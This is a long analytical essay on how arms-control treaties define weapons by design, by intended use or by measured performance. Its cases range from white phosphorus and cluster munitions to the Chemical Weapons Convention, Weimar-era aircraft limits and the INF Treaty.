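The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight to below 20/200, measured with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to read what people with normal sight can read at 200 feet. This threshold makes the harm measurable, but a lawyer still has to show that somebody designed the laser to cause it.

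### Incendiary weapons and white phosphorus

The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons uses the narrower word "primarily". It covers munitions "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons" by a chemical reaction. It excludes munitions with "incidental" incendiary effects, such as illuminants, tracers and smoke.

White phosphorus burns at around 815°C and can burn flesh to the bone. *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, lists its military uses: making smokescreens, lighting up or marking targets, setting fire to fuel and ammunition, and driving people out of fortifications so that other weapons can hit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't cover white phosphorus munitions used this way, because armies use them to burn rather than to poison. Protocol III of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which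 restricts incendiary weapons, doesn't cover them either, because their main purpose is to make smoke.

Critics and defenders generally read the definition the same way and mostly dispute whether it is acceptable. Ibbotson and Shang (2025) argue that white phosphorus munitions fall outside the definition because their primary purpose is to produce smoke or light and the fire is incidental. Human Rights Watch agrees that the protocol does not clearly cover these munitions but calls this a loophole, because the burns they cause are as bad as those from the weapons it does cover, or worse.

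It is harder to call a shell's incendiary effects "incidental" when an army buys the shell partly because it starts fires. If the specification gave smoke and fire equal weight, neither purpose would be primary, and the shell would probably still fall outside the definition. A white phosphorus bomb built mainly to burn down buildings would be an incendiary weapon, because the definition applies to the munition and not to the chemical.

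The drafters knew how severe white phosphorus burns were when they excluded it. At a 1974 conference of government experts in Lucerne, burn specialists testified that burns from napalm and white phosphorus were deeper and more painful than other burns. Some states objected to excluding white phosphorus. States that wanted a complete ban on incendiary weapons settled for a weaker protocol, hoping to strengthen it later.

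Even if the protocol's definition included white phosphorus, its strictest rule, a ban on attacks in "concentrations of civilians", would apply only to incendiary weapons dropped from aircraft. Artillery shells would come under a weaker rule. On 3 March 2026 Israeli artillery fired at least two white phosphorus shells over homes in Yohmor, in southern Lebanon. Human Rights Watch considers the attack unlawful anyway under the general ban on indiscriminate attacks, because each airburst spreads burning wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across.

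CCW states have discussed the problem since 2010, but they decide by consensus, and Russia in particular has blocked dedicated talks. A few countries again stopped a proposal for such talks at the review conference in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *HRW official says Israel's white phosphorus use violated international law*.

### Vehicle mines that a person can set off

In 1996 an amended CCW protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Campaigners feared that a government could keep a mine meant for both people and vehicles by calling vehicles its main target. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention omitted "primarily" from its definition.

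The convention also covers anti-handling devices, which make a vehicle mine explode if somebody tries to lift it. A mine designed to be detonated by a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has such a device. But the convention defines the device as one that reacts when someone tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it.

States still disagree about vehicle mines with sensitive fuzes. The American M21 anti-tank mine needs roughly 130 kilograms of pressure to go off. If soldiers screw in its tilt rod, which is meant to catch the underside of a tank, a sideways push of less than two kilograms is enough. Somebody walking through long grass could supply that. (The United States has not joined the convention, but other countries have made similar mines.)

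Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross regard a mine as anti-personnel, whatever its label, if its fuze allows a person to set it off by accident. Other states, including Britain, have maintained that the convention does not cover vehicle mines at all and that they should be discussed under the CCW. One argument for this view is that the text requires the mine to be "designed" to be exploded by a person, when the drafters could have written "capable of being" exploded.

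The word "intentionally" supports the first reading. If every vehicle mine were exempt, the drafters would have had little reason to limit the exemption to devices that react to deliberate interference. A maker who fits such a light trigger also knows that people will set it off. But knowing about an effect is not quite the same as designing for it, and the member states have never settled the question.

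The definition works better for Claymore mines, which fire steel balls in one direction. A Claymore is an anti-personnel mine under the convention if it has a tripwire, but not if a soldier sets it off by remote command, so an inspector can tell the difference by looking for the tripwire.

### The five conditions for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and later kill civilians. The Convention on Cluster Munitions covers any conventional munition "designed to disperse or release" explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then excludes weapons that have five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions":

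- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, which limits both the area it hits and the number of duds.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, which rules out the small bomblets that armies used to scatter by the hundred.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object, such as a tank.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not find a target.
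- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if the self-destruction fails, for instance because its battery runs down.

A weapon must meet all five conditions. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell does, because it releases two heavy submunitions that use sensors to search for armoured vehicles and can self-destruct and self-deactivate. The American CBU-105 bomb also has sensors and both safety features, but it releases ten canisters of four warheads each, so it fails the first condition whether one counts canisters or warheads.

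The drafters could have set a maximum failure rate, as some governments wanted, but bomblets can fail far more often in combat than in tests. The Israeli M85, which had a mechanical self-destruct fuze, failed about 1 per cent of the time in tests, but researchers who studied strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated a rate nearer 10 per cent. Test ranges lack the soft ground and vegetation that stop fuzes from working.

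Checking a munition against the five conditions mostly means counting, weighing and looking for parts. Only the condition on targets still contains the word "designed". A munition that meets all five stays legal under the convention even if it leaves many duds, because the humanitarian aim in the opening words sets no separate performance standard. The conditions also suited Germany, France and Sweden, which already made weapons that met them.

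### Arguments for and against design tests

Design tests are popular partly because they exclude civilian goods. Rebels can bolt a machine gun to a pickup truck, but nobody designed the truck as a weapon, so its manufacturer has nothing to declare. However, the converted truck is also excluded unless the rule adds "or modified".

The maker of a weapon also knows what it is for. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions draws on this knowledge by requiring states to check whether each new weapon would be legal. States need not publish the result, though, and a government that wants a weapon has a reason to describe its purpose favourably. Still, a large weapons programme involves many engineers, buyers and instructors, and it is difficult to keep a false account consistent across all their documents.

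A common objection to defining weapons by purpose is that states can relabel banned ones, as Finland did. The 1947 treaty banned "any self-propelled or guided missiles". In the early 1960s Finland argued that the drafters had meant long-range attack weapons like the German V-2, since defensive missiles had not existed at the time. Pauli Järvenpää's chapter in Tanner recounts that Britain worried about what Finland would reinterpret next, but agreed in October 1962 on condition that Finland buy about as many missiles from Britain as from the Soviet Union. Finland then bought air-to-air missiles from the Soviet Union and anti-tank missiles from Britain. In 1983 it obtained banned naval mines in the same way, again without any change to the treaty's text.

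The missile clause, however, was a flat ban with no design test, and Finland interpreted it as if it depended on a missile's purpose. Finland interpreted a numerical limit just as flexibly. It took its limit of 60 aircraft to cover only combat aircraft, and in 1951 a British attaché counted 123 aircraft in all. Finland succeeded in each case because the powers that could object either consented or let the matter drop, and they might have done the same under better wording.

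Weapons with several roles are a problem for design tests that use the word "primarily", because a state can choose which role to emphasise. The laser protocol largely solves this by covering weapons designed to blind as "one of their combat functions". The same phrase in a rule on incendiary weapons could cover white phosphorus shells that an army ordered for both smoke and burning, so armies that want one shell for several jobs would resist it.

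The most serious objection is that a weapon can cause terrible harm it was not designed to cause. A farmer who walks into the tilt rod of an anti-tank mine can set it off, even though it was designed to destroy tanks. Drafters can respond with rules on use, such as the laser protocol's requirement to take precautions against blinding people with lawful lasers, or with physical conditions like those for cluster munitions. A definition based on harm alone would be much harder to limit. For example, defining incendiary weapons as those that can start a fire would cover almost any high-explosive shell.

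## Chemical and biological weapons defined by intended use

An inspector can infer the designer's purpose from a bomb bay or a tripwire, but not from a sample of chlorine, because waterworks and gas shells use the same substance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore rely on the general purpose criterion, which classifies a substance mainly by what its holder intends to use it for.

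### Article II, step by step

Article II of the chemical convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, publishes the text.

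To apply this definition, a lawyer first asks whether the substance is a toxic chemical or a precursor. A toxic chemical is one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. It can have any origin, so plant poisons qualify as well as synthetic nerve agents. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. Read literally, that includes table salt, which manufacturers use to make chlorine.

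The lawyer then asks what the holder wants the substance for. The convention permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

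Finally, the type and quantity have to fit the purpose. A government can't justify keeping the nerve agent sarin by claiming it is for killing rats, because nobody needs sarin for that. Testing gas masks is a valid reason to keep some sarin, but not 50 tonnes.

The words "as long as" in the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition make type and quantity a separate condition from intent. Read literally, the definition covers a toxic chemical held for innocent purposes if the quantity is far too large for them, as well as a small bottle held to poison someone. The criterion is therefore less subjective than the phrase "intended use" suggests. The definition also treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the exception applies, which in practice leaves the holder to explain why they have it.

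### The same tank of isopropanol in two places

Isopropanol is a common solvent and the alcohol in many hand sanitisers. It is also a precursor, because it is one of the two main ingredients of binary sarin, a weapon in which the nerve agent forms when the ingredients mix.

Suppose a manufacturer has 133 tonnes of isopropanol in a tank. Its plant makes 100,000 tonnes a year, so the tank holds about half a day's output, and the buyers are paint and sanitiser companies. The quantity and the buyers are both consistent with ordinary commercial use, so the isopropanol is not a chemical weapon.

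Now put the same 133 tonnes in the depot of an army unit with 500 soldiers, whose commander explains that they clean equipment with it. At a generous litre per soldier per month, the unit needs 6,000 litres a year, or about 4.7 tonnes. The depot holds a 28-year supply. Cleaning is a permitted purpose, but the quantity does not fit it, and the stock fails the test unless the commander has a better account. (If the depot supplies 14,000 soldiers, for instance, the same tank lasts only a year.)

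If the unit had kept four tonnes, the amount alone would not have raised suspicion, but the four tonnes would still have been a weapon if the unit meant to mix them with the other ingredient of sarin.

Syria declared a stock of isopropanol after it joined the convention in 2013. *All Syrian Category 1 chemicals destroyed* (2014), a news report on the website of the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, gives the amount as 133 tonnes. Syria also had 581 tonnes of DF, the other ingredient of sarin, according to the OPCW (2014). DF has almost no use outside nerve agents, so its presence in the same programme made the purpose of the isopropanol clear. Although most hospitals keep some isopropanol, inspectors counted Syria's stock in Category 1, the class for the most dangerous chemical weapons and their components. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) describes how inspectors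 verified its destruction inside the country.

### Why shells and factories get a different test

Article II applies a design test to hardware. A munition or device is a chemical weapon if its makers "specifically designed" it to cause death or other harm through the toxic chemicals it releases. Equipment is also covered if it was "specifically designed" for use directly with such munitions.

A test based on designed purpose would work badly for the chemicals themselves. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the 1930s while looking for insecticides, so such a test might classify them as pesticides rather than weapons. Phosgene, which caused many deaths in the First World War, is now used to make plastics.

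An intent test would work just as badly for shells, because an army could say that it planned to use its empty gas shells for training. Under the design test, that claim would not exempt them. The shells count even when empty because the definition covers chemicals, munitions and equipment "together or separately". In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that they belonged to Category 3, the class for unfilled munitions and related equipment. The bombs were still chemical weapons even though the government that had acquired them fell in 2024 and its successor wanted to be rid of them.

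The rule for factories is stricter still. A production facility includes equipment "designed, constructed or used" since 1946 for the last stage of making certain chemicals, or for filling weapons. A single past use is enough, whatever the present owner intends. The chemicals covered are the listed agents and any others that can serve as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country. That limit sets a figure for civilian demand, which the 1954 protocol on West European armaments had not done.

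### How negotiators arrived at the criterion

After the First World War, governments looked for a way to limit poison gas by type or quantity but found none. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's site The Trench, describes a January 1922 report by experts at the Washington Naval Conference. The experts thought it was impossible to restrict the manufacture of particular gases because several had large and growing peacetime uses. Some delegates believed laws could limit quantities, but most considered even that impracticable.

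The problem came back in 1925 at a Geneva conference on arms traffic, where the United States proposed restricting the trade in poison gases. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the delegates had no good way to tell a legitimate shipment from a military one. Countries without a chemical industry also feared that a trade ban would leave them at the mercy of countries with one. The conference instead settled for the Geneva Protocol's ban on use in war.

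Committees of the League of Nations kept working on the question. According to The Trench, the criterion first appeared in full in the draft treaty of the 1932–34 disarmament conference, which never became law. The criterion relies on type and quantity, which the 1922 experts had dismissed, but it compares them with a purpose rather than a fixed limit. The 1954 protocol applied part of this idea.

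Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention brought the criterion into a worldwide treaty in 1972. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including prophylaxis (preventing disease) and protection. The word "intended" does not appear. Formally, a laboratory must be able to justify the agents and toxins it holds, and its private plans matter because they undermine that justification.

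The chemical treaty took another twenty years. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the talks wrote that the key terms were extremely difficult to define and that delegates settled the last of them only in the final phase.

| | Biological convention, 1972 | Chemical convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| **Substances** | Types and quantities with no peaceful justification | All toxic chemicals and precursors, unless intent, type and quantity fit a permitted purpose |
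| **Hardware** | "Designed" to use the agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict | "Specifically designed" to harm through toxic chemicals |
| **Permitted purposes** | Prophylactic, protective and other peaceful ones | The same, plus law enforcement and military uses that do not rely on toxicity |
| **Use in war** | Banned by later agreement on what Article I means | Banned in Article I |
| **Lists of agents** | None | Three schedules |
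| **Routine inspections** | None | By the OPCW |

### What the schedules do

The chemical convention's three lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for verification but do not define chemical weapons. Article II uses them to define riot control agents and production facilities, but its definitions of toxic chemicals and precursors mention them only in parentheses, as lists of chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures". *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the choice of chemicals reflects their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness. A company that makes a listed chemical may have to declare its plant, and may also have to admit inspectors, depending on the chemical and the amount. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals can also be inspected.

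A listed chemical can therefore be legal, as phosgene is when used to make plastics, and an unlisted one, such as chlorine, can be a weapon. The rules for unlisted organic chemicals do not cover chlorine either, because it is an element. Syria could buy it to treat water and had to declare a stock only if it meant to use it as a weapon. NDTV reported that the OPCW was still deeply concerned by reports of chlorine attacks when it announced that Syria's declared arsenal was completely destroyed. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

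An ordinary industrial cylinder does not meet the design test for a munition, because its maker built it to store gas. The Douma cylinders had fins and frames attached, which arguably made each assembly a munition. Either way, the chlorine inside became a weapon when someone set it aside for an attack. The intended-use criterion made that chlorine illegal but did not help inspectors detect it beforehand, since routine declarations would not have shown where Syria's chlorine went.

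The convention also covers toxic chemicals that are not on its schedules. None of the Novichok agents, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, was listed in March 2018, when somebody used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. The convention still covered them because they were toxic chemicals and attempted murder is not a permitted purpose.

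States added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, effective June 2020. Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW found a nerve agent structurally similar to the newly listed ones but not itself listed. If the treaty covered only scheduled chemicals, a small change to the molecule would have put the agent outside it. Britain and the United States accused Russia of violating the convention, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Both demanded that Russia declare and destroy any remaining chemical weapons, including Novichok agents. Russia denied responsibility and did not accept that such an agent had been used on its territory.

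### Tear gas, anaesthetics and the police

The convention classes the tear gas that police use as a riot control agent, meaning an unlisted chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects, which soon wear off. A chemical counts as toxic if it can cause temporary incapacitation, so every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical. Chayes, Meselson and Smith concluded in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that the criterion applies fully to tear gas. Police may have it only in types and amounts that suit police work.

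Negotiators settled whether tear gas could be used in war only in the last week of the talks. In a note in the Conference on Disarmament document, the chairman warned that irritants could develop into a new generation of "non-lethal" chemical weapons, and that nobody could then tell ordinary chemical warfare units from non-lethal ones. Article I therefore bans riot control agents as a "method of warfare", so a tear gas grenade that is lawful in policing can be unlawful in combat.

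Russia is now accused of breaking that rule in Ukraine. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain endorsed a Ukrainian report that Russian forces use riot control agents on the battlefield, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Evidence of such use comes from the battlefield because declarations would reveal little. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) requires a state to name each riot control agent it holds but not to give the amount, and the treaty kept this rule. Some delegations had wanted states to declare toxicity data and munition types as well, while others opposed declaring these agents at all.

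A harder dispute concerns drugs that act on the brain, such as anaesthetics and strong opioids. In October 2002, Russian special forces released an aerosol of such drugs to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and 125 people died from it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. These drugs are not riot control agents, because their effects go well beyond brief irritation. But the convention permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may also use them for other tasks. If those tasks include ending a siege, Russia had a permitted purpose, and the dispute is about whether the drug suited that purpose.

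An editorial in the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin (1994) had already discussed whether the law enforcement clause could be stretched to allow weapons of war. It suggested, as one possible reading, that the explicit ban on tear gas in warfare was only an extra safeguard and did not weaken the criterion.

In December 2021 the convention's members voted on the question. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares the aerosolised use of these drugs "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The reasoning, which draws on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, is that the margin between sedating and killing can be very small because an aerosol spreads unevenly through a room, people react differently to the same dose, and police need the drug to work fast. The decision also states that munitions specifically designed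 to harm people by releasing such aerosols are chemical weapons.

The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS that the decision named no chemicals, although about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, pharmaceuticals and elsewhere. The complaint has some merit, because police who want to comply must work out for themselves which drugs count. But the decision concerns only aerosols for law enforcement and explicitly leaves other permitted purposes unaffected, so hospitals can still use anaesthetics. A list would also have invited evasion through unlisted chemicals, a risk the Novichok case made plain. The U.S. State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report* gives a further motive, concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

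The decision interprets the treaty and does not amend it, so the states that voted no may dispute how far it binds them. It is also expressly based on the current state of science, which the advisory board has been asked to keep monitoring. The board has proposed a workshop on these chemicals before the next review conference, due in 2028 (OPCW, 2025).

### Can anyone inspect an intention?

Critics of the intended-use criterion point out that inspectors cannot measure a government's plans the way they can measure a tank. A government can also lie about its plans or change them quickly.

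Defenders reply that plans leave evidence, and Iraq's biological programme is the best example. In the 1990s, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said it was for hospital diagnosis, but its hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms over several years, and much of the medium had come in large drums better suited to a factory than a hospital. The quantity and packaging had contradicted the stated purpose before Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme.

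Declarations help because they commit a government to an account that inspectors can check. From April 2014 an OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with samples, site visits and interviews with people from the weapons programme. Trapp counts twelve visits by November 2015. But proving that the declaration was incomplete did not reveal the missing weapons. According to Al-Monitor, Syria did not declare a further production facility, another chemical for making nerve agents and more empty munitions until it had a new government. The inspectors had far more access than a routine industrial inspection gives, so the case should worry defenders of the intended-use criterion.

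Quantity is least useful as evidence of intended use when a poison is meant to kill one person. A lethal dose is tiny, and a laboratory could plausibly explain a much larger stock as research material. In February 2026, five European governments announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Alexei Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) calls poisoning the "highly likely" cause of death.

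The Insider's *The study had nothing to do with treatment* looks for evidence of purpose in a 2014 paper on epibatidine from a Russian state institute. The paper's title presents it as painkiller research, but only a few lines concern pain relief, and most of it covers toxic effects and ways to detect the substance in blood. On its own, this is suggestive but weak evidence of a weapons purpose, because drug trials also require toxicity tests and blood measurements, and research on detecting poisons can be protective.

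An inspection might not have settled the matter either. In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, former OPCW official Marc-Michael Blum says the toxin probably came from an ordinary chemical laboratory, which could remove the traces before inspectors arrived. The convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another country, but no state has ever done so.

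The reply to the critics is therefore strongest for large programmes. An army that wants to fight with gas needs tonnes of it, along with shells, filling machines and trained troops, and it is hard to give an innocent explanation for all of these together. The reply is weaker for a single murder, where the criterion is mostly useful afterwards, for establishing that the act was illegal.

### Why the biological convention gets less from the same rule

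Russia's envoy to the OPCW responded to the epibatidine accusation by arguing that only the biological convention covers toxins. However, the chemical convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and its Schedule 1 lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The choice of treaty matters in practice because, as Meduza explains, a complaint under the biological convention goes to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

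The biological convention has no inspection body and no compulsory declarations. Members agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many do not, and nobody is assigned to check the reports. A government may be asked to justify its stocks but never has to show them. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not a hidden stockpile.

Quantity is also weaker evidence of intended use for biological agents. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have more than 16 million descendants after twelve hours, so a small, easily justified culture can become a large one within days. An army therefore has much less need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could weigh. Vaccine plants and weapons plants can also use the same fermenters.

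Biology only partly explains why the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify. After joining the convention, the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme behind a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each. Inspectors with access could have asked what product needed that capacity and who was buying it, just as they asked about Iraq's growth medium. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

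The chemical convention can fill part of the gap for toxins. By November 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council had agreed to strengthen the organisation's capacity for toxin analysis. This followed a proposal for a laboratory network, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* supported. The network will not help with anthrax or plague, which are living organisms and are covered only by the biological convention.

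## Weapons defined by measured or tested performance

After the First World War, the Allies set limits on the speed, height and load of German aircraft that applied whatever the owner intended. In May 1922 Germany accepted nine rules of this kind for telling civil aircraft from military ones. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, whether a tank of isopropanol counts as a weapon depends largely on what its holder plans to do with it.

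### The nine rules for German aircraft

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force but did not define a military aircraft. In May 1921, Germany promised to accept whatever definition the Allies chose, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*. *Bauverbot und Begriffsbestimmungen* (Vocke, 1981) reports that the Allies had threatened to occupy the Ruhr if Germany refused. The Allies lifted a ban on aircraft construction a year later, once the rules were ready.

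Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from July 1922, summarises the rules. An aeroplane was military if it could fly without a pilot or take military fittings. It was also military if it exceeded any of these limits:

- a ceiling of 4,000 metres
- a speed of 170 km/h, at a height of 2,000 metres
- a useful load of 600 kilograms, including crew and instruments
- a prescribed maximum of fuel

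Single-seat aircraft, a category that included most fighters, could have no more than 60 horsepower. Rigid airships could hold up to 30,000 cubic metres of gas, and other types of airship had lower limits. Under the last two rules, Germany had to register its factories, aircraft and pilots, and could keep only as many spare engines and parts as its civil aircraft needed.

The limits covered speed, height, fuel and load, all of which matter in a warplane. Speed and height help a bomber get past fighters and guns, fuel gives it range, and a plane that carries passengers can carry the same weight of bombs instead. With two crew members on board, the 600-kilogram limit left room for four or five passengers.

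British aircraft flying to Germany faced a different test. In Hansard (1923), the air minister, Samuel Hoare, defines a British civil aircraft as one "designed for commercial use only, and not of a military type". The Allies therefore judged their own aircraft by purpose, but applied capability thresholds to those of Germany, which they did not trust. They also made an exception for an ally, the United States, by letting a German firm build it an airship of about 70,000 cubic metres, more than twice the limit.

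A small Allied body, the Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, enforced the rules. Manufacturers had to send it a description of each new aircraft before they started building, so it often judged predicted rather than measured performance. The Allies also applied the rules to existing aircraft. Vocke describes a four-engined airliner, finished in 1920 at the Zeppelin works in Staaken, that could carry 12 to 18 passengers at more than 200 km/h. The best fighters of the time were hardly faster, and the Allies had the airliner scrapped in November 1922. They also grounded or destroyed some wartime aircraft already obsolete as weapons, including six that a government survey office used for aerial photography.

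German manufacturers objected that no sharp line between civil and military aircraft existed yet, and that the limits made flying more dangerous. Papers Past's *German Aircraft* reports that an international airline association held that two-thirds of an aircraft's engine power should be enough for normal cruising, leaving the pilot a third in reserve for bad weather. Reducing engine power to meet a military limit may use up that reserve.

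### The revision of 1925 and the agreement of 1926

In March 1924 Germany asked the Allies to relax the rules because aviation had advanced. Allied experts heard the German case and unanimously recommended changes, which the Allies announced in June 1925. According to Hansard, the main changes raised the speed limit to 180 km/h, an increase of only 6 per cent, and the useful load limit to 900 kilograms, an increase of 50 per cent.

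By then airliners had outgrown the rules. Vocke (1981), in *Entwicklung der Zivilluftfahrt ab 1922*, describes how the manufacturer Junkers disguised its three-engined G 24 as a "G 23" with weaker engines to get the committee's approval. Only a more powerful, unapproved version made economic sense, so in 1925 it flew on German routes with Swiss and Swedish registrations. In September the German transport ministry reprimanded Junkers for publicly naming three of the "Swedish" aircraft after German places, and the *Dresden* became the *Diana*.

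The agreement of May 1926, printed in the League of Nations' *Treaty Series*, ended the fixed performance limits. It kept the ban on armour and weapon fittings and required Germany to keep lists of its factories, aircraft, engines, pilots and airlines for the League. The lists were not very new, since the 1922 rules had already required registration.

The agreement also kept a performance test, but without numerical limits. Germany had to require a licence for any aircraft with the technical characteristics of "modern fighting aeroplanes", judged by features such as speed, rate of climb and the ratio of weight to engine power, and could grant one only for races and record attempts. The standard would rise as fighters improved, without a new negotiation, but it was vaguer than a speed limit, and Germany itself decided which aircraft met it.

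The German case is good evidence that fixed limits on an improving civilian technology go out of date quickly. The Allies took 15 months to answer Germany's request, and their new figures were already too low for the latest airliners. Technology only partly explains why the limits ended. Relations between France and Germany had improved since the Locarno treaties of 1925, and Germany could put pressure on Allied airlines. The U.S. Department of State's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)* notes that under a 1923 decree Germany confiscated 14 French commercial aircraft that had flown over its territory without permission. The victors had also imposed the rules on Germany, and Tanner argues that such coercion prevents controls from becoming lasting agreements.

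The Junkers Ju 52, an airliner of the early 1930s, exceeded both the 1922 and the 1925 limits and became one of the new German air force's first bombers, so the revision does not show that the limits were aimed at the wrong characteristics. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) acknowledges that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. The lists did not prevent rearmament. New aircraft registrations rose from about 177 in 1932 to 510 in 1933, and Germany announced in October 1933 that it was leaving the League.

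### Warships and tanks

Limits on purely military equipment have lasted better, partly because no civilian industry needs them raised, but they still depend on careful measurement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined a capital ship, in practice a battleship or battlecruiser, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had a gun with a calibre of more than 8 inches. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

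A ship's weight depends on what is on board, so the treaty defined a "standard displacement" that included the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. Without that exclusion, navies that sailed long distances, such as Britain's and America's, would have had to give up guns or armour to carry more fuel.

Naval architects soon designed ships to fit the treaty limits. Several navies built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons because the limits on carriers applied only to those of more than 10,000 tons. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered carriers of any size. It also divided cruisers into two classes, according to whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches in calibre. Japan then built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and replaced them with 8-inch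 guns after the treaties had lapsed.

Foreign observers can estimate a gun's calibre from photographs, but a ship's displacement is much harder to judge. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff worked out that it displaced well over 10,000 tons. Before that, other governments had largely relied on the figure Italy reported.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 battle tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. To count as a battle tank, a tracked armoured vehicle had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes empty and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank with a 76-millimetre gun, weighed only about 14 tonnes, so it counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle", a category with its own ceiling.

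The tank definition also excluded vehicles "designed and equipped primarily to transport combat troops", which is a test of purpose, but most cases could be decided by weight and gun alone.

As airliners became faster and heavier, more civilian aircraft exceeded the German aircraft limits, which were meant for bombers. Tanks also became heavier, but they stayed above the CFE minimum weight and so remained covered. A minimum weight fails when weapons become smaller. The small drones that have destroyed many tanks in Ukraine weigh a few kilograms, and no CFE category was written to cover them.

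### The INF Treaty's range band

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc after their motors burn out, and cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft. Despite the treaty's name, it applied whether or not a missile carried a nuclear warhead.

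The upper limit came from earlier talks on long-range missiles, in which the two sides had defined an intercontinental missile as one that could fly further than 5,500 kilometres. This was their figure for the shortest distance between the north-eastern continental United States and the north-western Soviet Union.

A missile's range is harder to establish than a gun's calibre. A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so export rules for missiles pair range with payload. The INF Treaty instead defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance to which it had been tested. It defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could fly in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, even if nobody had flown it that far.

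The treaty named the existing missiles it covered, so nobody had to prove their range. One was the Soviet SS-23, which the Soviet leadership agreed to destroy even though Soviet officers said it could fly only 400 kilometres.

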